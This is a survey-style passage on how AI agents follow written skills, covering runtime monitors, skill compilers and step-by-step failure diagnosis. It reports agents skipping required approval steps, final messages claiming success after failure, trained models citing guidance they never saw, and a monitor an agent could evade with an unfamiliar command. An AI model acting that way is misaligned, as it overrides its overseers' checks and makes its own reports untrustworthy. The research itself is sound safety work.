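An agent can follow the most prominent instruction in a skill and miss another that limits the first. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such dependencies between instructions into eight types. The examples here are possible additions to the weekly report.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Something must hold before an action | A person approves the file before the agent sends it |
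| Postcondition | The task is incomplete without a follow-up | Delete the local copy after sending |
| Constraint | An action is allowed only within a limit | Send the file only to the partner's address |
| Conjunction | Several obligations apply together | Remove both "name" and "email" |
| Fallback | A second route applies only if the first fails | Use last night's backup if the database is down |
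| Exception | A condition cancels the default | Send no report in a holiday week |
| Override | The stronger of two clauses applies | A legal hold blocks even an approved file |
| Conflict | Two clauses can't both be satisfied | Send by noon, but wait for a manager who returns at two |

Chen and colleagues built 86 test cases from public skills. Each has a realistic request, a folder of files to work on and a program that grades the outcome. The program checks the commands the agent ran and the files it left behind, because the agent's final message may claim success even when the agent failed. In one case, a skill for clinical notes required deleting sensitive files after processing. The agent changed the upload software as requested but left the sensitive files on disk.

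The share of unsafe runs ranged from 35% for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code to 70% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. This gap may overstate Opus's advantage, because another 35% of its runs were inconclusive and each agent was clearly safe in only 30%. Agents violated preconditions, such as the approval step in the weekly report, in 38% to 86% of the relevant cases, depending on the model. Failure rates for fallbacks were lower, at 18% or less.

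These figures aren't estimates of how often agents fail in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues selected cases with serious consequences, and some of the requests put mild pressure on the agent to finish quickly. Their grader also marks a run as unsafe if it finds any evidence of a violation, even if it also finds evidence of compliance. In a check on 16 runs, giving priority to the evidence of compliance would have cut the unsafe rate from 37.5% to 18.8%. The researchers defend their rule by arguing that evidence of a violation was usually an action by the agent, while evidence of compliance was often just a mention of the right idea.

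Wording explains part of the problem. Three people read the skills in 12 cases where an agent had failed and judged none of them ambiguous. But when Chen and colleagues rewrote those skills to make the dependencies more prominent, violations fell from 11 to 5. In a separate test on 11 failed cases, they told the agent to write a checklist of the skill's conditions before starting and review it before finishing, which left 4 violations. Both samples are small, but they suggest that clearer wording and reminders help, though not enough to protect an important approval step.

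### Compiling the skill into a program

Another approach is to let a conventional program control the order of the steps and call the model only when a step needs judgement. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a skill file into such a program. Its main example is a public skill for complying with HIPAA, the US law on health data. The skill requires an agent to recognise protected health information. Before sending any to an outside company, the agent must confirm that the company has signed a business associate agreement, a contract obliging it to protect the data.

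The compiler works in four stages.

1. A language model extracts the skill's requirements. For each one it records the source passage, the conditions under which it applies, and whether it is required, optional or prohibited. The model then compares this list with the skill to look for omissions.
2. The model builds a graph from a fixed set of 13 instructions, such as choosing between alternatives, fetching a value from outside and branching. Links give the order of the instructions, and named values carry results between them. Each value has a declared type, so a step that expects the status of an agreement can't receive a patient's name.
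3. The compiler validates the graph. Some checks are mechanical, such as whether the types match and every tool exists. Others rely on the model, including whether the graph really carries out each requirement. The compiler repairs the faults it finds, or gives up after a set number of attempts.
4. Fixed rules translate the graph into a program in a language called Jac. No model takes part in this stage, so it can't introduce a new misreading of the skill.

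For the health-data example, the important part of the graph looks roughly like this:

```
SELECT   does the input contain protected health information?
  if yes:
    OBSERVE  the company's agreement status in the registry
    BRANCH   valid      -> ACT: send the data to the company
             otherwise  -> RETURN: blocked
```

On the "yes" branch, the program can't reach the sending step without going through the agreement check. But the language model still decides whether the input contains protected information, and if it wrongly returns "no", the program won't take that branch. The model also writes any text the task needs. Where a skill leaves a subtask open, such as a clinical review, the program can make sure the review starts at the right time, but an agent decides how to conduct it.

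Dantanarayana and colleagues tested 11 skills, such as privacy audits and clinical reports, in which following the procedure is part of getting the right result. They ran three tasks per skill, three times each, on four models, including Claude Opus 5. When the models read the skill files directly, their mean adherence ranged from 26.2% to 54.0%. With programs compiled by Opus 5, all four models reached 100%. With programs compiled by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they reached between 96.4% and 100%. Rewriting the instructions helped far less. An automatic optimiser that revised the skill files over 45 trials raised GPT-4o's adherence only from 32.6% to 37.2%.

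The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers measured it. GPT-5 drafted the lists of requirements, which human experts then corrected, and GPT-5 also judged whether each run met them. For compiled runs it could examine the program as well as the trace, but direct runs had no program to examine. The scoring rules also penalise ordering mistakes heavily, since one such mistake can cause a run to fail several requirements.

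The perfect scores are somewhat suspicious as well. On average, the programs compiled by Opus 5 built 83.7% of the requirements into their structure and left the rest as instructions to the model. Yet Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 100% with these programs, up from 26.2% on its own. Either the remaining requirements were easy, or the judge was lenient. SkillsBench, a separate set of 87 tasks with its own automatic checks, provides better evidence that compiling helps. There, the compiled skills raised scores by 3.5 to 35.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

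If a compiler misreads a procedure, the program it produces can repeat the mistake on every run. Suppose the model took the agreement rule to cover only new suppliers. The graph could pass every mechanical check, and the program would still send data to old suppliers without checking anything. Dantanarayana and colleagues say that passing validation doesn't prove the compiler read the source correctly, and the programs compiled by GPT-5.6 Sol left out 2.5% of the experts' requirements. Formal verification could prove that a program satisfies a stated rule, but not that the rule matches what the skill's author meant. A consistent mistake should at least be easier to reproduce than one a model makes occasionally, and each requirement links to its source passage, so a human reviewer has somewhere to start.

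### Monitoring the agent during the run

A monitor can leave the model in control but check each action before the agent performs it. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds one using hooks, which are points where an agent product lets outside software inspect or block an action. A language model first extracts from the skill file a list of steps, their prerequisites, and which steps the agent must complete before it can finish. It then uses traces of successful and failed runs to identify which commands correspond to each step and which have tended to precede failure, and it writes advice for individual steps.

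During a run, the monitor uses this information to track which steps the agent has completed. If the agent tries an action that belongs to a later step, the monitor blocks it and explains what is missing. The monitor also blocks the agent's first attempt at an action associated with past failures, but allows it if the agent tries again. When the agent starts a new step, the monitor adds the relevant advice to the agent's context. At the end, it rejects the final answer if a required step is missing. In one run, an agent working on economic data tried to adjust for inflation before converting quarterly figures to annual ones. The monitor blocked the adjustment, and the agent went back and converted the figures.

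Lu and colleagues tested this with 15 skills and four combinations of agent and model. With the monitor, average task success rose from 62.6% to 77.7%, and results varied less between repeated runs. These figures don't measure adherence, and they cover only skills that every combination had already used successfully at least once. Most of the gain seems to have come from the advice. When the researchers removed it but kept the blocking, average success was about 65%, less than three percentage points above that of agents with no monitor.

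This monitor would be too permissive for the approval step in the weekly report. It allows any action it doesn't recognise, so an agent could bypass the check by sending the file with an unfamiliar command. If the monitor crashes, the action proceeds. That makes sense for a tool meant to help agents finish their work, but an office that requires approval would want the mail system to block the file unless it had a valid approval. SkillSentry also assumes the skill file is correct, so, like a compiler, it can enforce a bad procedure.

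### When the readable copy is no longer in use

All these methods try to make an executor follow readable instructions. Other systems turn readable instructions into a faster form that people can't easily read, as Doyle wanted his program to do when it compiled plans into primitives.

Two examples come from programs that model human thinking. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the 1980s. When Soar's rules don't settle what to do next, it works on the problem as a subgoal. A mechanism called chunking then creates a new rule that links the facts the solution depended on to the result. The next time those facts hold, Soar applies the rule and skips the reasoning. John Anderson's ACT-R can begin a task by retrieving instructions from memory one at a time. A mechanism called production compilation merges two rules that run in succession. If the first rule retrieved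 a fact for the second, the merged rule has that fact built in. With practice, ACT-R comes to use the merged rules and stops retrieving the instructions.

If an ACT-R program prepared the weekly report, it might end up with a rule that removes the "name" and "email" columns without retrieving the instructions from memory. If someone then added "contact" to the stored instructions, the rule would still remove only "name" and "email". The instructions would be correct, but the program would no longer be using them.

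Researchers now do something similar by training skills into a model's weights, partly because agents rarely use skill files. An agent successfully loaded a skill and then took further action in only 3.2% of the runs collected for *SkillCore* (2026). Training also avoids putting the same text in the context every time. *SKILL0* (2026) provides skills during training and removes them entirely when the model is in use. *SIRI* (2026) trains a model to reproduce actions from runs in which a skill improved the result, then discards the collection of skills. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) gives each skill its own small set of additional weights, which replaces the body of the skill file at run time.

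After this kind of training, editing the skill file doesn't change the trained copy. If the file is no longer in the context, the edit has no effect until somebody retrains the model. If the file is still there, the agent might follow either the new text or its trained habit. The problem is easier to manage when each skill has its own set of weights, because the office can remove the old set and train a replacement. This is much harder when one set of weights contains many skills. A compiled program also goes out of date when someone edits its source, but updating it only requires running the compiler again. In every case, the office needs a record of which version of the file produced the copy in use.

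It can also be difficult to tell whether a model has absorbed a skill. Running the model with and without the skill's file shows whether the file helps, but it can make no difference either because the model already knows the skill or because it fails both times. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,251 skills with four models. A published version of this test, applied with one task per skill, discarded over half of the skills for which the model failed both with and without the file. The paper instead scores the model without the file and trusts a high score only if the file helps some other model. This method's verdicts agreed more often from one task to another, with a kappa of 0.42 against 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also differed between models. Even a correct verdict shows only that the model can do the task without the file, not that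 it will do it the way the current file requires.

Training can leave a model referring to instructions it hasn't read. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) examines a common method in which a model performs tasks with a skill in its context, and developers then train it on its successful runs with the skill removed. In one run, the model said it needed to create a missing file "according to the task guidance". Training on that run rewards the model for mentioning guidance it can no longer see, and trained models can learn to do this. Someone reading such a model's trace might conclude that it had consulted the current skill file when it had no skill file in its context.

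## Asking the system about its own procedures

A language model can refer to guidance it hasn't read, so an agent's own account of its procedures is unreliable. Having a conventional program look up the answers is safer. The program can answer some questions from the procedure library alone, such as which procedures send files out of the office. For others, it needs the agent's current goals, a model of what the agent's actions do, or the trace of an earlier run.

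### Searching the library

Pattern matching can find every procedure that does a certain thing. The pattern is a fragment of a procedure with blanks in it, and the program returns each procedure that contains the fragment, along with whatever fills the blanks. A search of the office's plan rules might look like this:

```
find   Plan, File, Recipient
where  the body of Plan contains send(File, Recipient)
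and    Recipient is outside the office
```

The search returns `weekly_report`, with the table as the file and the partner as the recipient. But suppose another plan has the subgoal `!archived(T)`, and the archive is on another company's server. The program will miss that plan unless it also searches the plans that can achieve each subgoal. If the upload happens inside a script, the program has to search the script too. Skill files are harder to search because one author may write "send" and another "pass it on to the partner". Recognizing that these mean the same thing takes a language model, which can make mistakes.

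A program can find out what must hold before a step by reading the step's recorded preconditions. The last step of the weekly report has only one, that the approval exists. But people usually want to know what must be true at the start for the agent to reach that step. The program can work this out by collecting the preconditions of all the steps and crossing out those that an earlier step brings about. Fetching the table gives the agent its copy, and asking a colleague produces the approval. The remaining conditions are that the database is reachable and that the copy is in its final form. The second remains only because no step has it as a postcondition. A person can tell that removing the columns puts the copy in its final form, but a program can't unless somebody has recorded the connection.

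### Why this, and why not something else?

When a BDI agent takes on a subgoal, its interpreter keeps a record of the goal that required it. A program can answer "Why are you doing this?" by following these records upward. For example, it might answer that the agent is asking the deputy to look at a file because it needs approval to send the weekly report.

In a behaviour tree, the branches above the running action serve the same purpose. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) reviews earlier systems that answer "What are you doing?" by describing the running node and "Why?" by describing a node above it. Such answers can be true but of little use. If someone asks why the agent removes email addresses, it can answer from the plan rule only that this is part of sending the report, because the rule leaves out the privacy reason.

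People often have an alternative in mind when they ask why. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, extends an earlier method to cover questions such as "Why did you ask the deputy instead of the manager?" Suppose the agent's procedure is to ask the manager if she is in, and otherwise to ask the deputy if he is in. A full explanation of why it asked the deputy would include:

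- the goal of sending the weekly report
- the conditions that made the action possible, namely that the database was reachable, the copy was in its final form and the deputy was in
- the condition that ruled out the alternative, which is that the manager was not in.

If both people had been available and the procedure had allowed either one, the explanation would also include the agent's preference for the deputy.

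To answer the contrastive question, the program removes whatever doesn't bear on the choice between the two people. It removes the goal, since asking the manager would have served it equally well. It also removes the database, on the assumption that anyone who questions the approval step accepts the steps before it. The remaining answer is that the copy was ready, the deputy was in and the manager wasn't. In Winikoff's own example, about an agent fetching coffee, the full answer has six items and the contrastive answer has two. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the length of the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same even when full explanations grew beyond ten items.

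Often the person doesn't name the alternative. The program then considers every option the agent could have taken at that point and keeps any item that helps explain why the agent rejected at least one of them.

Love and colleagues answer contrastive questions (why the robot did one thing rather than another) by looking for a change that would have led to the other outcome. Their program builds a causal model from the behaviour tree, using extra information about which facts each node reads and changes. It then changes one of those facts, recalculates everything that depends on it, and checks whether the robot would have taken the other action. In their example, a robot running a memory exercise ends it after a wrong answer instead of repeating the sequence. The explanation is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. Because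 the program stores snapshots of earlier states, it can also trace a decision back to an earlier event.

### What if, and what happened?

A program answers "What would happen if?" by running the procedure on a model of the office. Suppose the database goes down just after the agent fetches the table. In the behaviour-tree version, the agent already has the table, so it skips fetching and the report still goes out. If the table has the new "contact" column instead, the simulation won't predict that the partner rejects the file unless the model includes the partner's requirements.

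To answer questions about the past, the system must search its trace. If someone asks whether a colleague approved Monday's file, it can look up the approval at 10:14. This works only if the trace records what the system actually did, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

### The Eva robot

Eva was a robot head made by Hanson Robotics, which also made the robot Sophia. Its early behaviours were trees hard-coded in Python. If someone walked into an empty room, Eva looked surprised. If a second person arrived during a conversation, the program chose at random whether Eva would glance at the newcomer. A programmer could read this code, but the rest of the robot's software couldn't query it.

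Developers at OpenCog, an open-source AI project, wanted a robot to reason about its own behaviour. *World Models*, a draft design from September 2016, puts the robot's state and actions into the AtomSpace, OpenCog's graph store. The developers argued that learning and reasoning programs have no practical way to examine state kept inside an ordinary Python or C++ class.

The draft calls the actions "verbs", and the same verb can apply to different things. "Turn left" moves the head when applied to the motors. When applied to the self-model, the part of the graph that describes the robot, it records that the head has turned. Applying it to a model of a hypothetical future would help predict how an audience might react. A reasoner could also use a verb in a statement such as "if I stick out my tongue, people will laugh".

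To handle a command like "Look left!", the prototype first used a parser to find the grammatical links between the words. Hand-written rules turned the result into a simpler, standard form, and more rules translated that into a small control language, in which a command is a verb followed by a direction or a facial expression. This grammar resolved some ambiguities, since "look" followed by a direction moves the eyes, while "look happy" changes the face. Finally, one rule issued the command that would move the robot's animated head, and two others updated the self-model with the head's new gaze direction or expression.

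Much of the design was still a plan:

| Ability | Status in September 2016 |
|---|---|
| Obeying commands to look, turn or change expression | Built |
| Recording the current expression, gaze, wakefulness and visible faces | Built |
| Answering questions about the current state | Prototyped |
| Remembering commands and replaying them as a performance | Planned |
| Trying out actions on a model of the future | Planned |
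| Answering "Why did you smile?" | On a list of ideas |

A program could therefore find out where Eva was looking, but not why.

The draft also acknowledges a flaw in the prototype. The rule for movement left its command at a fixed point in the graph, where another component, the action orchestrator, could pick it up and decide whether to perform it. The two rules that updated the self-model didn't wait for that decision. This caused no trouble at the time, because the orchestrator performed every command. But if it had skipped one, perhaps because two commands conflicted, the self-model might have recorded a smile while the robot's face stayed still. Someone who asked about Eva's expression would then have got a wrong answer, even though the query itself worked correctly.

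A system's answers about what it did are reliable only if its records match what it actually did. The reporting agent could easily have the same flaw. If it writes "sent" in its trace when it hands the file to the mail program, the trace will show a successful delivery even if the message bounces. It should wait for confirmation from the mail server before writing "sent", though even that wouldn't prove that anyone at the partner organisation had opened the file.

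The behaviour code later moved to OpenCog's main repository. According to OpenCog's *Eva Robot ROS Sensory+Motor API* (2015), the robot's sensory software was used daily into 2017, and its repository last changed in May 2018.

### Plans and self-knowledge in logic

GLAIR, a design for robots and simulated characters from the University at Buffalo, stores an agent's plans as beliefs. Shapiro and Bona (2010), in *The GLAIR Cognitive Architecture*, define four kinds of statement about acts, which cover preconditions, effects, ways to perform an act and ways to achieve a goal. Part of the weekly report might look like this:

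```
Precondition(send(copy), approved(copy))
Effect(send(copy), has(partner, copy))
in(manager)   => GoalPlan(approved(copy), ask(manager))
away(manager) => GoalPlan(approved(copy), ask(deputy))
```

If someone asks the agent how it would get approval today, it reasons backward from the goal to a plan whose condition holds. It reasons the same way when it acts, so its answer and its behaviour draw on the same statements. The agent also stores the assumptions behind each belief it derives, so a program can find out why a particular plan applies. People can add plans by stating them, as when they taught an early GLAIR agent, in English, that one way to clear a block's support is to pick up the block and put it on the table.

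GLAIR had a weakness similar to Eva's. After performing an act, the agent added all the act's listed effects to its beliefs without checking that they had occurred. Shapiro and Bona call this naive and say they intended to change it. They had already built some agents that believed only the effects they sensed, but those agents had no effect statements, so they couldn't use them to predict what would happen if they sent the file.

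GLAIR agents also could record only the basic act in progress, such as asking the deputy, and not the larger task it belonged to. Shapiro and Bona left recording the larger task for future work. Without that record, a program can look up how to prepare the weekly report but can't determine whether the agent is preparing it now.

*Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents* (Liu and Schubert, 2011) describes a simulated agent called ME, short for Motivated Explorer, that also needed to recognise the limits of its knowledge. ME could work, take lessons, buy food and answer questions in a world of five locations. Each action has one definition that ME uses for planning and another that determines what happens in the simulation, so a fire, for example, can interrupt a walk that ME expected to finish. After each action, ME updates its knowledge partly from what it can observe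 around it.

Many planning programs treat anything they have no record of as false. ME does this for most facts about itself. Its knowledge base has no record that it can dance, so when someone asks, it answers that it can't. It makes this assumption less readily about people and other objects. Asked whether the apple juice is tasty, it answers that it doesn't know, since it has no record either way and may not be able to observe taste.

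The reporting agent needs the same distinction. Suppose someone asks whether it sent Monday's file to anyone besides the partner, and the trace contains no other delivery. The agent is justified in answering "no" if every way of sending a file leaves an entry in the trace. If it could also have used a script that records nothing, the correct answer is that it can't tell from the trace.

ME also used its knowledge of its actions to plan. Over ten runs of 40 steps, it earned an average of 1,260.85 points when it looked three steps ahead, and lost an average of 627.65 when it chose at random among the available actions. Liu and Schubert interpret the difference as a benefit of self-awareness. But choosing at random removes planning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of self-knowledge. The published dialogues cover only ME's knowledge of itself and the world. The user never asks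 why ME chose an action, although its planner had compared the expected rewards.

### Whether explanations help people

A correct explanation may still be of little use to its reader. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a study in which people watched a simulated robot cross a floor of a building. They had a map and could ask for explanations that revealed details missing from it. They then judged whether the robot's plan would work and whether it was the best available, and a reward scheme discouraged wrong answers. Most judged correctly, and most found the explanations useful and easy to understand.

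Winikoff's study had less encouraging results. It analysed responses from 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and a third got none. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17. In two of the six scenarios, people who got a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

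People didn't consistently prefer the contrastive explanations either. They favoured them in two scenarios and the full explanations in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. A contrastive answer can leave out the relevant reason if it compares the action with an alternative the reader never considered. In one scenario, the answer explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip.

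Trust is also a limited measure of how well an explanation serves an overseer. Winikoff describes the systems in the study as trustworthy, so more trust in them was a good result. The study didn't test whether an explanation would help someone notice a mistake, and an explanation that made people more confident in a reporting agent that was faulty would do harm.

Language models can produce more natural explanations than a program that fills in templates, but not necessarily better ones. Love and colleagues cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of a behaviour tree less understandable and less trustworthy than templated ones.

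### Judgements inside a step

In the memory exercise, the program can explain that a frustration level of 0.8 led the robot to stop, but the behaviour tree doesn't contain the reason the software estimated the level at 0.8. If the estimate was wrong, the explanation still describes the robot's decision correctly, but the caregiver who reads it learns nothing about the mistake.

Symbolic systems have this limit too. Shapiro and Bona note that GLAIR agents have no insight into how they perform their basic acts, because those are ordinary program code beneath the reasoning layer. In language models, much more of the work happens inside steps that are closed to the agent in this way. The reporting agent's skill file requires it to stop and ask about any column it hasn't seen before. Suppose it comes across a new column, "contact", and carries on without asking. A program can find the instruction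 in the file and confirm from the trace that the agent didn't ask, but it can't determine whether the model overlooked the instruction, mistook "contact" for a familiar column, or decided that the column was harmless. All three are plausible, since even the best models in the tests of skill-following left out a large share of required actions.

If someone asked the model why it carried on, it would probably give a sensible reason, but because the model itself made the judgement, there is no explicit structure to check that reason against. Love and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation of a behaviour tree is not guaranteed to match how the tree reached its decision. A program can at least check that explanation against the tree. The office could save the exact input and run the step again several times, with the column renamed "email_2" in some of the runs. If the agent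 stopped to ask in those runs, the column's name probably mattered. This evidence would come from an experiment on the model and could not be obtained by querying the procedure.

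## Finding the step that caused a failure

When the partner rejects the weekly report, the staff know that something went wrong but not what to change. AI researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. A process with many parts produces a single result, and someone has to work out how much each part contributed. A complete trace helps by showing what the agent did, but it doesn't show what the agent should have done differently.

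### Causes that need different repairs

At least six kinds of cause could lie behind a bad report.

| Cause | Example | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | Step 2 removes "name" but not "email" | The step |
| Missing precondition | The agent fetches the table before all the week's data is in it | The conditions for starting the step |
| Wrong choice of procedure | The agent uses the procedure for internal reports, which keeps the names | The description of when each procedure applies |
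| Executor didn't follow the text | Step 3 requires approval, but the agent sends the file without asking | The wording, the model or the enforcement |
| Changed world | Someone adds a "contact" column to the table | Whatever assumed that the table would stay the same |
| Wrong goal | The partner needed monthly totals, not a weekly table | The goal, which people have to settle |

If the agent ignored a correct step, rewriting the step may make it wrong and probably won't fix the problem. The causes also overlap. Step 2 was right when someone wrote it and became wrong when the "contact" column appeared, so the failure was caused by both a changed world and a wrong step.

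*PRECEPT* (2026) makes similar distinctions for coding agents that consult a library of written security principles. A principle may be missing, unread, misapplied or too strict, and each cause leaves different evidence. For example, a record of which documents the agent opened can reveal that it didn't read a principle, which can't be determined from the finished code alone. In one case, the agent had read the relevant principle but wrote a check that let a malicious address through. *PRECEPT* treats this as a misapplied principle, and the remedy is to edit the library's existing content.

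The fault may also lie outside the agent, for instance if the partner's software wrongly rejects a valid file. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether models could tell an agent's mistakes from defects in the task. On a set of software tasks, human judges agreed with each other almost perfectly (kappa 0.929). The best automated judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with permission to run code and tests, came close at 0.833. Weaker models tended to blame the task and defend the agent with plausible arguments. An office that relied on one of them might blame the partner and change nothing.

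### Comparing the trace with expectations

A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails. An agent can carry on, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later.

Postconditions can narrow the search. A program goes through the trace in order, checks the state after each step against that step's postcondition, and stops at the first postcondition that fails. Later steps can't have caused that failure, so the fault lies in that step or an earlier one. If the earlier postconditions were strict enough to catch any relevant mistake, the fault must lie in the step where the check failed.

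In the week of the rejection, every postcondition in the original procedure held. Nobody had written down the expectation that the partner would accept the file. Adding it to step 4 as a postcondition would make the program stop there, even though step 4 correctly delivered the file it received. An agent that repaired step 4 because it reported the error might change the file format or send the same file again.

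The office would do better to give step 2 a postcondition that matches its purpose, for example, that the copy contains only the columns the partner has agreed to receive.

| After this step | Expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the table | The agent has this week's table | Held |
| 2. Remove columns | The copy contains only the agreed columns | Failed, because "contact" is still there |
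| 3. Get approval | A person has approved this copy | Held |
| 4. Send | The partner accepts the file | Failed |

The program now stops at step 2. It could even have stopped the agent before the file went out.

Several recent systems also separate the place where an error appears from the place where it began. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) finds the point where a chain of reasoning becomes clearly inconsistent, then searches earlier steps for the source of the error. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) traces data and control flow backward from the final step. A diagnosis agent decides whether each suspicious step formed the error, passed it on, or failed to expose, limit or check it. In the weekly report, step 2 formed the error by leaving "contact" in the copy, step 3 failed to expose it, and step 4 passed it on. The office might reasonably repair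 both the removal and the approval.

A failed check shows only that the trace doesn't match the expectation, and the expectation may be wrong. If the partner later agrees to receive contact details but nobody updates the list of agreed columns, the program will identify step 2 as faulty even though the file was correct.

### Matching failures to known patterns

Meta-AQUA, a program from the 1990s, applied the same method to its own reasoning. It read simple stories and generated explanations for the characters' actions. When an explanation turned out to be wrong, it examined a trace of its reasoning to find the cause of the mistake.

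Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, define a reasoning failure by comparing the outcome the program expected with the one it got. A contradiction occurs when the two differ, an impasse when the program tried to form an expectation but couldn't, and a surprise when it should have formed one but never tried. They also include unexpected successes and expected events that never happen. The partner's rejection was a surprise in this sense, because the original procedure contained no expectation about acceptance.

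The causes of these symptoms lie in the program's knowledge, goals, reasoning methods or input, any of which may be missing or wrong. Cox and Ram also distinguish knowledge the program lacks from knowledge it has but fails to retrieve. To represent forgetting, they adapted Jon Doyle's logic of belief so that an item could be in long-term memory but not in working memory. Similarly, an office may have no rule about new columns, or it may have one in a file that its agent didn't open.

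Meta-AQUA traced symptoms to their causes using a library of explanation patterns, each of which describes a common way for reasoning to go wrong. In one story, a police dog barks at a vase and an officer finds marijuana inside. The program handled this story as follows.

1. It believed that dogs bark only at living things and only when threatened, so a dog barking at a vase was an anomaly. It guessed that the vase had threatened the dog.
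2. A later sentence explained that the dog barks when it detects the drug. This contradicted the guess, so the program stopped reading and turned to its trace.
3. It used the symptom to look up a pattern in which a program meets a new situation and applies a familiar but unsuitable explanation. It fitted the pattern to the trace and checked that the pattern's conditions held.
4. The pattern identified three faults. The program had no explanation involving drug detection, it had retrieved the wrong explanation, and its definition of barking was too narrow.
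5. The pattern also supplied learning goals, which are statements of what the program needs to know. One was to reconcile the definition of barking with the story. Another was to tell the two explanations apart, which first required a general version of the new one.
6. A planner put the repairs in order. The program broadened its definition of barking, generalised the new explanation, stored it, and changed the conditions for retrieving each explanation so that it wouldn't confuse them again.

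The order in step 6 matters because the later repairs use the definition of barking. If the program had organised its explanations before changing the definition, it would have organised them around the old one. After these repairs, when given a story in which a dog barked at a refrigerator, the program predicted that the police would find drugs there.

In tests on generated stories, Meta-AQUA performed significantly better when it set explicit learning goals than when it went straight from a failure to a learning method. Applying learning methods in an arbitrary order could make it perform worse than not learning at all. These results are some of the best early evidence that a system should identify what is wrong before changing anything.

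However, the program that generated the stories included every explanation Meta-AQUA needed, so Meta-AQUA could read the right answer after a wrong guess. A partner who rejects a file, by contrast, may give no reason. Someone also had to write the explanation patterns, and Meta-AQUA cannot diagnose a failure that fits none of them. The program could not check its repairs, because Cox and Ram had not implemented the final stage of their algorithm, which would have evaluated what Meta-AQUA learned.

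### Checking reasoning against an ideal

A designer can also describe how the reasoning should go instead of listing all the ways it can fail. Susan Fox took this approach in ROBBIE, a program that planned routes through simulated streets by retrieving an old route and adapting it. *Introspective Learning for Case-Based Planning* (Fox, 1995) gives the example of a driver who discovers on the way to an interview that a street is one-way. The driver knew one-way streets existed but hadn't thought to check for them, so the fault lay in the planning and not in a lack of knowledge.

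ROBBIE's model of ideal reasoning consists of assertions about what should be true before, during and after each stage. For example, the planner should retrieve exactly one old route, and no other route in memory should be more similar to the current problem. A monitor compares these assertions with what the planner does. When one fails, the monitor follows links to related assertions to check whether an earlier one also failed. If the planner produces a poor route, the monitor might trace the failure back to the index, the set of features that ROBBIE uses to look up old routes. If the index lacked a relevant feature, ROBBIE adds it.

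ROBBIE performed much better when it could repair its index as well as store new routes. The advantage grew when the problems came in random order, because storing routes alone then became less effective. But on one sequence of problems, the index repairs made almost no difference.

An ideal model can detect a failure nobody has seen before, as long as the failure violates an assertion. But its assertions may not cover the cause. For example, if the assertions about the weekly report check only whether the agent retrieves and follows the right procedure, they will all hold even when that procedure is out of date.

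In 2005 Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis proposed a more general cycle, the metacognitive loop, to help systems cope with situations their designers hadn't anticipated. The system notes that something has violated an expectation, assesses the problem, and guides a response. The reporting agent could note the rejection, assess whether it looks like a delivery problem or an objection to the content, and either resend the file or stop and ask a person. It doesn't have to find the exact cause before it responds, because stopping next week's report is sensible under several diagnoses. The loop still needs a way to make the assessment, such as Meta-AQUA's patterns or ROBBIE's assertions.

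### How well language models find the step

Language models can read an ordinary trace and propose a cause for the failure without a hand-built library of patterns. Researchers usually test this by giving a model traces of failed runs and comparing the step it identifies in each with the one people marked as the cause.

An influential early test was the Who&When benchmark of 2025, which collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best accuracy for the exact step was 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), using Claude Sonnet 4, raised step-level accuracy to 51.59% on the benchmark's automatically generated systems and 27.59% on its hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on failures with known causes, and the model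 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

Newer data sets are much larger, but the problem still looks hard. *Who&When Pro* replayed the successful beginning of a run exactly, inserted a mistake, and let the run continue, which produced 12,326 failures with a known error at a known step. *VERSE* (2026), a system that improves the software around a model, was tested on locating faults in 208 failed coding runs that people had annotated. Its first choice was a marked step 22.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a random choice, so a system that relied on it to make revisions would usually edit the wrong place. VERSE came within three steps of a marked one 39.9% of the time.

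The annotations also have problems. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on existing sets of failures. A method that scores high on one of those sets may therefore just be favoring the last step. That would work badly for the weekly report, where the last step sends the file. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a failure often has more than one defensible cause, so careful annotators can disagree.

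A mistake in the trace of a failed run may be harmless, or may have caused the failure only in combination with another mistake. *VERSE* inserted single faults into successful runs, and only 35.7% of them caused failure. The rate was 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop and 0.4% for cutting off part of the context. Two faults together caused failure 81% of the time.

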